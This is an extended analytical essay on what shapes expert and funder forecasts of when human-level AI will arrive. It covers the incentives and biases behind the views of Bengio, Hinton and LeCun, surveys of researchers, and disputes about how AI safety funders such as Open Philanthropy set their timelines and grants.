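Bengio changed his mind for different reasons. He had believed that neural networks still could not reason deliberately, and he first looked for ChatGPT's failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little besides the amount of computing and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method of his own that might supply the missing ability. If more computing and data were already improving reasoning, and his method might supply the rest, human-level AI could be much nearer than he had thought.

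Bengio's last reason depends partly on confidence in his own research, which few scientists judge impartially. His estimate is also not independent of Hinton's, because he cites Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge on the advantages of digital minds. Both men gave the same range, Hinton with little confidence and Bengio with 90% confidence. Bengio may have reached that range himself, or he may have adopted Hinton's and become more confident in it than Hinton was.

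### Bengio's account of his own motives

Bengio's essay also explains why he had avoided the question of catastrophic risk. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of AI that surpasses people. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for his career, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He writes that people want to believe they are doing good, and they find comfort in reassuring arguments because it is painful to think their work might be destructive.

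Scientists rarely describe their own motivated reasoning so openly. But Bengio says that he looked away from the risks, not that he distorted his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. He says he estimated "decades to centuries" because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. The late date then became one reason not to worry. If human-level AI was far off, society would enjoy the benefits of AI long before the dangers arrived, and it was too early to design safety measures for systems that nobody could yet describe. His account is therefore good evidence that a late date was comforting to believe, but weaker evidence that he believed it because it was comforting.

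Another reason for caution is that people can't observe what causes their own beliefs, and someone who has changed his mind may find it natural to describe his former view as a bias. People also tidy such stories as they remember and retell them. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, but in his own essay he first hunts for mistakes and is gradually won over. Retelling may explain the difference, or the two accounts may describe different moments.

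Testimony of this kind also comes from an unrepresentative group. A researcher who asked himself the same questions and decided that his late date for AGI was sound would have little reason to publish an essay about it. If we had essays only from people who changed their minds, late dates would look more biased than early ones.

Bengio writes that bias probably still affects him, and asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. His conclusion does at least go against what he now wishes were true. He opens his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* by saying he would really like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry, and in the essay he worries about his young grandchild. But he has since built a public role on these concerns. According to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, he took on the first "State of the Science" report on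 the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Returning to an estimate of "decades to centuries" would now hurt his reputation, which it would not have done in early 2023.

### What LeCun's view cost him and what it earned

LeCun's case counts against the view that employers determine beliefs. In February 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. That June, Meta set up a new division to pursue superintelligence, and LeCun later told the Financial Times that the people hired for it were entirely focused on language models. He left Meta in November 2025. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports that he had found staying politically difficult, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported LeCun's research.

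LeCun therefore held the view while it conflicted with his employer's plans, and profited from it only afterwards. In March 2026 his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. AMI builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict the consequences of actions. The money can't have caused a belief that LeCun had already stated in public, but it gives him a strong reason to keep that belief. If language models did reach human-level intelligence, the company would lose much of its reason to exist. His statements since the fundraising therefore deserve less weight than those he made at Meta.

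His position has shifted in both directions since then. In June 2026 he conceded that better language models could be one path, though a slow one. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he was again calling them a dead end.

LeCun also has no fundraising incentive to say that AGI is far away. He told the June audience that AMI's approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", and his investors gain if language models fall short and world models succeed soon. His doubts about language models don't by themselves mean that he expects AGI to take a long time.

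LeCun could still have had a career motive before the money. AMI grew out of a project inside FAIR, the research laboratory he joined Facebook to start in 2013, so he had spent years on a rival method before he left. That work gives him a reason to want language models to fail, and it also means he has thought hard about what they lack.

### The standing of AGI in academic research

All three men trained in a field where talking about human-level AI could damage a reputation. A 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) traces this to the field's "winters", when support collapsed after researchers had promised too much. According to AAAI (2025), even many machine-learning researchers used to avoid calling their own work "artificial intelligence" and stressed its statistical rigour instead. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and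 philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over that role.

The subject wasn't completely taboo. In 2008 the society's president commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which met in California the following February. Its remit included human-level abilities and the possible loss of human control. But in its description of the panel, AAAI discussed these matters alongside films and science fiction, and promised to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. A young researcher could reasonably conclude that the respectable response was to calm the public. In such a field, only an early date needs defending, and this may have influenced Bengio's estimate of "decades to centuries".

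The 2025 report came with a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune's article presented this as support for LeCun, but the support is limited because the question was about a method and gave no date. Someone who expects a new method to bring AGI by 2035 would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2150. Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer. Only 31% answered the part on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

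Motive may have shaped these views too. The report points out that the leading models cost too much for universities to develop, so academics have reason to hope that something besides scale matters. More than 60% of respondents also thought that a system close to human reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would work with explicit rules and representations. Some members of the society have presumably spent their careers in this older tradition of AI. But the respondents could also point to weaknesses that anyone could check in early 2025, such as poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning after training. Newer systems may have reduced some of these weaknesses, and a repeat of the survey would show whether the doubters changed their views in response.

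### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Perhaps many researchers dismiss the dangers of AI because they have never studied them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Overall, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

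People in the "tool" group knew less about AI safety. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation) and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity is associated with only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in opinion. Safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risks, could be responsible for much of this small correlation. The published shares by profession fit a total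 of 86 answers, which would mean 57 academics, 14 industry staff and only 8 safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that funded the study. About 90% of the people he emailed did not respond.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, we would expect the warnings to change opinions more, though a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test.

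On a scale from 1 to 5, industry staff in the survey rated the claim that existing methods can produce AGI at 2.29 and academics rated it at 2.40, so the survey doesn't support the idea that working in industry makes people confident about current methods. Safety researchers rated the claim at 3.57. They may have studied the question more closely, or chosen the job because they already believed the claim.

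Field's explanation, unfamiliarity with the arguments, fits Bengio's history badly. He read and understood Russell's arguments in 2019 but became alarmed only when ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his estimate of when AGI would arrive. LeCun is almost certainly familiar with the case for alarm too, since his two fellow prizewinners have made it in public for years.

### Loyalty or a different reading of the same systems

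LeCun uses the language of a dispute between camps. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he described effective altruism as "super toxic" in the same interview. These remarks could suggest that group identity shaped his view, but he made them in 2026, long after he had formed it, so they can't show where it came from. Hinton and Bengio don't follow a party line. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Hinton didn't, because he thought that China would carry on regardless.

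Hinton and LeCun have a real technical disagreement, though both start from the fact that language models learn from an enormous amount of text. At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun put all public internet text at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, more than 100,000 years to read. Yet he says a child takes in about as much through the eyes in four years (just under two megabytes a second, if the child is awake for eleven hours a day). He concludes that text alone is not enough to produce human-level intelligence. Hinton was struck by how much knowledge the same kind of system had packed into so few connections.

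Counting bytes doesn't settle how much can be learned from vision compared with text, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas a sentence can hold the result of years of someone's work. LeCun accepts that language models are strong at code, mathematics and law, but objects that they don't understand the physical world. He says that nobody has yet built a robot that can do what a cat can do. If AGI is defined to cover only cognitive work, the lack of such a robot would not delay it much. Part of his disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is therefore about what counts as human-level, and he has said that AGI is a misnomer because human intelligence is highly specialised.

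The order of events suggests that the three men read the same results differently. Hinton shortened his date before he left Google, LeCun doubted language models before he had a company to promote, and Bengio, who had no AI company to please, made the largest change. Attachment to their own research is harder to rule out. Hinton credits the training method he popularised, Bengio thought his own work might supply the missing reasoning, and LeCun thinks the answer is world models. Each knows his own area best but also has the most reason to overrate it, so an outsider who sees only their conclusions can't tell expertise from attachment.

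How the three revise their forecasts could help explain why they differ. If systems trained mostly on text learned to control robots as deftly as a cat controls its body, LeCun would have reason to change his mind, however AGI is defined. If such systems stopped improving at reasoning for several years, Hinton and Bengio should move their predicted dates for AGI later.

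## The 2019 charge that early dates bring money

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had taken part in private conversations about AI risk for several years, published an online essay whose title called short AI timelines a scam. She argued that people in AI had reasons to give early dates whether or not the dates were right. She thought most of them had deceived themselves as well as the public, rather than consciously lying. Her argument matters more now because much more money is at stake.

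### How the argument runs

Taylor first argued that people who give early dates raise more money, because anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union gave it €1.3 billion, and by 2013 many people considered it a failure.

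Taylor also described an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but wouldn't fully explain why, because the explanation might help others build AGI faster. A colleague of hers admired this justification as a lie that nobody could disprove. The secrecy may have been sincere, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the organisation had good reasons for its forecast.

Fear of a rival can justify a programme too. In 1982 the Japanese government started the Fifth Generation project to build intelligent machines, which alarmed American companies and the US Defense Department into starting their own programmes. The project fell far short of its goals. By 1992 some American computer scientists were saying privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get more government money. Taylor heard similar reasoning from people discussing AI risk, who said they had to build AGI first because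 DeepMind or China would not make it safe.

She also thought the field treated its critics as outsiders. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of his day in 1965, and he recalled that AI colleagues at MIT didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Her modern example was Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning. In 2018 Marcus pointed out that Bengio now seemed to share his doubts about deep learning. LeCun replied that he and Bengio were trying to fix the problem, while Marcus only criticised. A DeepMind researcher told Marcus to make his case at academic conferences, not in the New Yorker.

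Taylor objected that a critic can be right without having a solution. Requiring critics to offer one also keeps expectations high, because every proposed solution is another reason to expect AI soon. LeCun now illustrates her point, because he doubts language models but has high hopes for his own world models.

Taylor admitted that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for early AGI convincing. She assumed the case was weak, without trying to refute it, and explained why people might believe it anyway.

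### The replies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in AI safety read, objected first to the words "lie" and "scam". He said Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everyone else. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and many of the people Taylor criticised were professors. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have motives as well, because they sell advice, and warning that a new technology brings great opportunities and great risks helps them advertise it.

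Alexander also complained that Taylor had looked at only one side. He compared this to listing the reasons people are biased towards the Democratic Party without mentioning the similar reasons for bias towards the Republicans. If someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late dates, he argued, then Taylor's evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should change nobody's mind. Taylor replied that she couldn't honestly have written that other essay, and that courts still hear cases even though a lawyer can argue for anything.

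An essay arguing that researchers are pushed towards late dates would also be easy to write. It could start with the AI winters and the comfort Bengio took in a distant date. One commenter in 2019 briefly made this case, arguing that late dates were the dominant and respectable view and that researchers feared losing their funding if the hype collapsed. Taylor's examples show pressure towards early dates, which Alexander didn't deny, but they can't show that it outweighs the pressure towards late ones. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would measure both pressures.

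One of Taylor's examples was also weaker than it looked, because Zachary Lipton, a professor she had quoted among Marcus's critics, wrote that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus. Taylor added a note to the essay.

Other commenters defended secrecy, arguing that someone who expects AGI soon because two technologies fit together might bring it closer by explaining why. People who think AGI is far off can publish their reasons freely, so the public debate will tend to favour late dates. One commenter proposed a compromise in which forecasters publish their full probability distribution and say what share of their reasoning is private. Outsiders still couldn't check the private part, but they would know how much they were taking on trust.

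Six years later, one participant returned to the discussion and admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. This person wrote that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that others underrated it. Whether their dates were right is still open, since a 2019 forecast of AGI within 20 years runs until 2039.

### Who pays for AI safety now

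Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its staff once estimated that transformative AI would arrive around 2050. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The table shows rough estimates for the larger funders from the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), which counts Coefficient's 2025 grants slightly differently.

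| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
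| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

Including the smaller funders, the total is roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, though this counts some money twice because it passes through two funders.

The first reason Coefficient gives for spending faster is shorter timelines. This looks like what Taylor described, but here the funder changed its own mind. The head of the programme attributes the change to progress in AI, the companies' revenue growth and daily use of the tools, and adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if AGI were far off. Coefficient also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them.

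Coefficient's spending hasn't followed forecasts closely either. During 2025 the Metaculus date for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033, and the AI Futures forecasters also moved their dates later, yet its AI safety commitments doubled. It has also paid for research with unexciting forecasts, including the survey in which economists expected fairly ordinary growth. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a capable researcher has little need to exaggerate a date to get a grant.

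Dependence on a single funder is a more realistic worry. Coefficient recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and both publish work that people use to judge how near AGI is. Their staff might find it awkward to publish findings that suggested their funder was in too much of a hurry. But Epoch's data would be useful whether they pointed to early or late AGI, and anyone can check them.

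### Fortunes held in company shares

Much of the next wave of money will probably come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a promise worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The promises are voluntary and revocable, and within a week the company's value had fallen to a little over $1 trillion, according to the Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* in Dagens PS. At that value, the promised shares would be worth closer to $80 billion.

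The charities hoping for this money therefore have a financial interest in what investors expect of AI. If the charities persuaded the public that AGI was far off, the donations might shrink. This motive is stronger than the one Taylor described but less direct, and a single nonprofit's forecast is unlikely to move the share price.

Employees have more at stake. In May 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Someone who reached the limit by selling exactly a fifth kept shares worth $8 million at the company's $61.5 billion valuation. The valuation at the listing was 24 times higher, so those shares could have been worth up to $195 million, before dilution from new shares. Many employees can't sell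 most of their holdings until spring 2027, so for now their wealth depends heavily on other people's expectations of AI.

High pay at the companies is also raising pay at nonprofits. Coefficient encourages the organisations it funds to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for the best people. Alexander's observation that advocates of short timelines mostly worked at nonprofits was a good answer in 2019 but is weaker now.

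### Which came first, the belief or the job

Several of the people who are now rich joined the community long before it could make them rich. As doctoral students, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed which charities could do the most good. Another founder, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified with effective altruism, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient.) These stories show that they were interested in giving early on, but not that they expected AGI early. Kokotajlo, however, already expected AGI early when he joined OpenAI, and he later risked his shares there to keep his freedom to criticise the company.

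Newcomers are harder to judge, because the usual way into the field attracts people who feel that time is short. Coefficient sends them to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation it has funded, and to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that Todd co-founded. It also recommends the 80,000 Hours job board for finding openings at the organisations it funds, which are hiring. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 has little reason to take this route. One member of the community, on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree, argued that such degrees no longer make sense because it is better to reach a fire early with a weaker hose.

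AI companies recruit from the same community. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence division had combined. An attendee at the February 2026 summit on existential risk complained that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the companies.

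Another member described how selection and influence reinforce each other. People who feel the urgency join, become senior, set the research agenda and award the grants, and newcomers then adopt the outlook that wins grants. If this is right, whether the belief or the job came first depends on the generation. A commenter replied that the description might fit effective altruism but not the wider AI safety field, where they had mostly heard cautious statements.

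Fellowships could test this at little expense by asking all applicants, including those they reject, when they expect AGI, and asking again two years later. If the successful applicants' dates moved earlier and the others' didn't, the fellowship would be the likely cause. If both groups gave the same early dates when they applied and kept them, the belief would have come before the fellowship. The most informative comparison would be between applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed.

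### Whom people defer to

People in the community also pick up dates from one another. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke urged people who state a date to say whose judgement they are relying on. In one of Clarke's sample answers, the speaker says they thought for half an hour and put their own numbers into someone else's forecasting model.

In October 2022, Clarke and a colleague also surveyed 91 readers of two forums popular in the community about whom they deferred to most on timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's estimate, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, were next. Clarke and his colleague grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested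 on similar assumptions. Respondents volunteered, so the survey may not represent even the readers of those forums.

The many people who named themselves may have overstated their independence. One reader who had probably done so later said the answer came partly from confusion and partly from intuition absorbed from the people around them, including Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years. A commenter warned Clarke that when someone gives technical reasons for AI being a certain number of years away, listeners may use those reasons as an excuse to defer. Clarke replied that he had often done this himself.

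Deference makes a consensus look better supported than it is. If ten people at a conference all say 2033 and seven of them took the date from the same writer, a listener has heard at most four independent estimates. Clarke saw some value in groups working from different assumptions, as long as people know where the assumptions come from.

People also use dates to make small talk and to show which group they belong to. One exasperated member compared people who trade timelines to people who trade star signs. In another discussion, a member said that the people whose views deserved respect had medians between 2 and 40 years away, and that 50 years or more was "pretty silly". Someone objected that the most thorough investigation available had a median of 35 years and gave a 35% chance that AGI was more than 50 years away. Under a rule like the 2-to-40-year range, people would decide whether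 to listen to someone based on the date that person gave.

An early date may be losing its value as a sign that someone worries about AI. Ten years ago it set worried people apart, but now even many who are relaxed about the risks expect AGI within ten years, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*.

### What dissent costs

EA members who expect AGI to arrive late sometimes complain that nobody listens to them. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, which one of them published in December 2025, urged members to rethink their belief in early AGI when investment in AI collapsed. It predicted that the community would ignore this plea until then, and compared forecasters who keep postponing AGI to Elon Musk, who for about seven years running had promised self-driving Teslas within a year.

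The community's main answer to the charge made the date almost irrelevant. One commenter agreed that members expect AGI too soon and would lose some credibility. But he thought a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify the work, given that only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year were going into it. Others replied that the money could instead reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war. They also said that AI safety proposals contradict one another, since some people want to pause AI and others want their country to win the race. They argued that at least some of the work must therefore be doing harm, and that a pause would sacrifice benefits if the AI it stopped was merely useful.

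If 10% is enough, nobody needs a short timeline to belong, which reduces the pressure to conform. But a good argument for a late date then changes very little, which may be what the author experienced as not being heard. The post also said that AI could do little of financial value for businesses. That now looks wrong, because the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic have soared since then.

Another dissenter asked why nobody else was making what seemed an obvious point about timelines. A sympathetic reader answered that more people agreed than it appeared, but that it is hard to stay calm if you think AGI might kill everyone in two years. The reader added that the debate had become like politics, with people defending arguments because they helped their side. The dissenter accepted this and regretted the post's combative tone. Neither discussion shows anyone losing a job or a grant, but people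 who feared that would not have posted.

### Whether early dates deserve extra effort

AI safety workers have often had a professional reason to focus on short timelines even if they think them unlikely. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have prepared for it and the danger will be greater, so each person's work will matter more. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Mia Taylor (not the Taylor of the 2019 essay) question this reasoning in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare how much good a person could do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

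Longer timelines give the field more years to recruit, raise money and understand the problem. They also affect how much good it does to prevent an AI takeover. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the future would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also estimate that the future would be worth 55–90% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2045, when authoritarian countries would probably have more influence. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

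They think experienced researchers who can start at once may pass that test and should focus on early dates. Funders probably don't pass it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work on improving the future in ways other than preventing a takeover matters most if AGI is more than ten years away. MacAskill and Taylor call this a rough note, and the estimates depend on judgements about China and concentrated power that many people would dispute. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* still thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests people with identical forecasts should specialise, with company staff preparing for very early dates and high-school students for later ones.

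People can easily mistake the date someone plans around for the date she expects. Suppose she gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 45% in 2035 and 40% in 2045. She thinks her work would do three times as much good if AGI arrives in 2027 as it would if AGI arrives in 2045, and twice as much if it arrives in 2035. Weighting the chances by the good she could do, she should give 2027 about 26% of her attention. If she instead thinks her work would do twice as much good in 2027 and three times as much in 2035, she should give 2027 about 15%. Her forecast is the same in both calculations. But if she answers 26% when colleagues ask how likely AGI is by 2027, and they defer to her, their dates will move earlier although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

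## Open Philanthropy's 2050 estimate and its grants

Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that funding rewards predictions that AGI will arrive soon. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued nearly the opposite about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in AI safety. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He accused Open Philanthropy of settling on a comfortable AGI estimate of around 2050 and basing its grants on that date.

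### How Ajeya Cotra arrived at 2050

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the estimate in a 2020 report. She started with GPT-3, then the most advanced AI, which had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. She then made several guesses at how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods. Most of the guesses came from biology, so people call the report "Bio Anchors". Matching what a human brain computes in a lifetime would take about 10²⁸ operations, and repeating the evolution of all animals with brains would take about 10⁴¹. She also forecast how fast spending on training would grow, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the operations needed. From these forecasts she worked out when a company could first afford the training under each guess. She weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them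 and got a median of about 2050.

Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Matthew Barnett, who replied to Yudkowsky, pointed out that this standard is extreme. He still finds a median of about 2050 reasonable for AI that meets it, and his own median is 2045. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected much slower growth, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

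In 2020 most people would have called 2050 an early date. The machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' surveys put HLMI about ten years later. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, defended the report in public mostly against people who thought it too bold. In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he compared forecasting AI to climate science, where an outsider who reads only the experts' disputes over details will miss how far they all depart from conventional wisdom. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but he valued the method for setting limits on the date.

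### The accusation

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) said that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI to be 30 or more years away and had put the chance of "utter AI ruin" under 10%. In his view it had reached both beliefs by bad reasoning, let them control its funding, and promoted them over saner ones. He asked people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong. He recalled its staff telling him in person that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on Cotra's report and on another by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%.

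He also set a high bar for contrary evidence. He wanted a case from before ChatGPT's release in which someone who expected AGI sooner or thought the risk was higher had controlled substantial money, or in which Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Friendly internal debate and forum posts by mid-level staff wouldn't count.

Yudkowsky thought that researchers work out what a funder likes to hear, and that the funder selects people who already believe it. He didn't estimate how much each process contributed. He didn't think anyone had lied, and he granted that the staff were earnest, but he said they hadn't realised how hard it is to form beliefs about AGI dates "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends".

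He had a stake in the matter, since MIRI had sought money from the funder. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in a grant report that it could have given MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal a larger one would send. The commenter also passed on a rumour that academics had told the funder's staff that MIRI were cranks, and that the staff worried about their own credibility. If both accounts are true, the funder cared a good deal about how academics saw it, but the academics may not have been objecting to MIRI's AGI dates, since MIRI held other unpopular opinions.

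### What people around the funder believed

Nobody seriously disputed that 2050 was roughly Open Philanthropy's view. One respondent with some knowledge of its internal opinions agreed that it was fair to attribute to it, in about 2020, a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. Open Philanthropy also came close to confirming this in 2023, when it wrote that its published work on AI, including Cotra's, "broadly" represented the views of a panel of its staff.

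MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected transformative AI sooner than the estimate in Cotra's report. He recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers began arguing for timelines of five years, and that close advisers to the organisation's staff expected 10 to 20 years.

Yudkowsky was probably wrong to include Oxford's effective altruists in his accusation. In 2017, Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which staff drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's, and he kept the results. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was also Ord's own date. But the exercise was private, and Yudkowsky's complaint was about what the funder promoted and paid for.

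One commenter's recollection of a confidential talk in 2018 could explain why such dates stayed private. The commenter said the hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thinks this secrecy did a lot to shape what the funder believed and signalled.

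This is one person's memory of an event seven years earlier. The person wouldn't name the speakers, and nobody else in the discussion confirmed the story. MacAskill's account supports only the part about advisers with early dates. If the recollection is accurate, the advisers kept quiet for safety reasons, not for money, but the public still got a misleading picture, because people who read what the funder published in 2020 would have seen 2050 and couldn't have known that some of its closest advisers expected AI much sooner.

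Defenders also pointed to a model that Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's. He added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research before it becomes fully transformative, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. An engineer who worked on the model said that Davidson had its basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was more or less final well before ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy published the report about two months after that release.

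One defender of Open Philanthropy argued that it hadn't held the report back until early dates became respectable, because a timid bureaucracy couldn't have noticed the change of mood, revised its strategy, and polished and released a long report in two months. This is persuasive, particularly as its reports usually took over a year, including outside review. Still, its staff had a better model with an earlier date for about a year while the public had only the old one. An unpublished spreadsheet also falls short of what Yudkowsky had asked for.

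### Whether the date decided the grants

The main reply to Yudkowsky was that the median estimate hardly mattered for choosing grants. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued this in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said that many staff focused on worlds where AI came soon and the risk was high, even if they thought these worlds less likely, because they thought they could do more good there. He had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at such worlds. He quoted Karnofsky, who in 2016 put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10%. Karnofsky added that without this belief he would probably still have funded the area, but as a lower priority.

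Shlegeris gave his impression rather than a count of grants, and Redwood depends on Open Philanthropy's funding. But his argument fits the usual reasoning in the field, where people often plan around earlier dates than they expect. It also fits Karnofsky's 2016 statement, which was made too early to be an after-the-fact excuse. Another respondent, a former researcher at an AI safety centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that the beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research.

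Yudkowsky replied that a funder who says "this is probably many years away, but just in case" attracts papers that do more harm than good. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that his analysis suggests a 10% chance of sinking within a week. Shlegeris objected that, for the comparison to hold, the man would also have to be one of the main people preparing for an early sinking.

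The replies are less convincing about how much the funder spent than about what it chose to fund. Coefficient Giving gives shorter timelines as the first reason for its recent rise in spending. If expecting AGI sooner justifies spending more now, expecting it later probably held spending down in 2020. The size of that effect is unclear, because the field was far smaller then and may not have had many good projects to fund. The former researcher couldn't remember many that were ready to start in 2020, at least in public communication.

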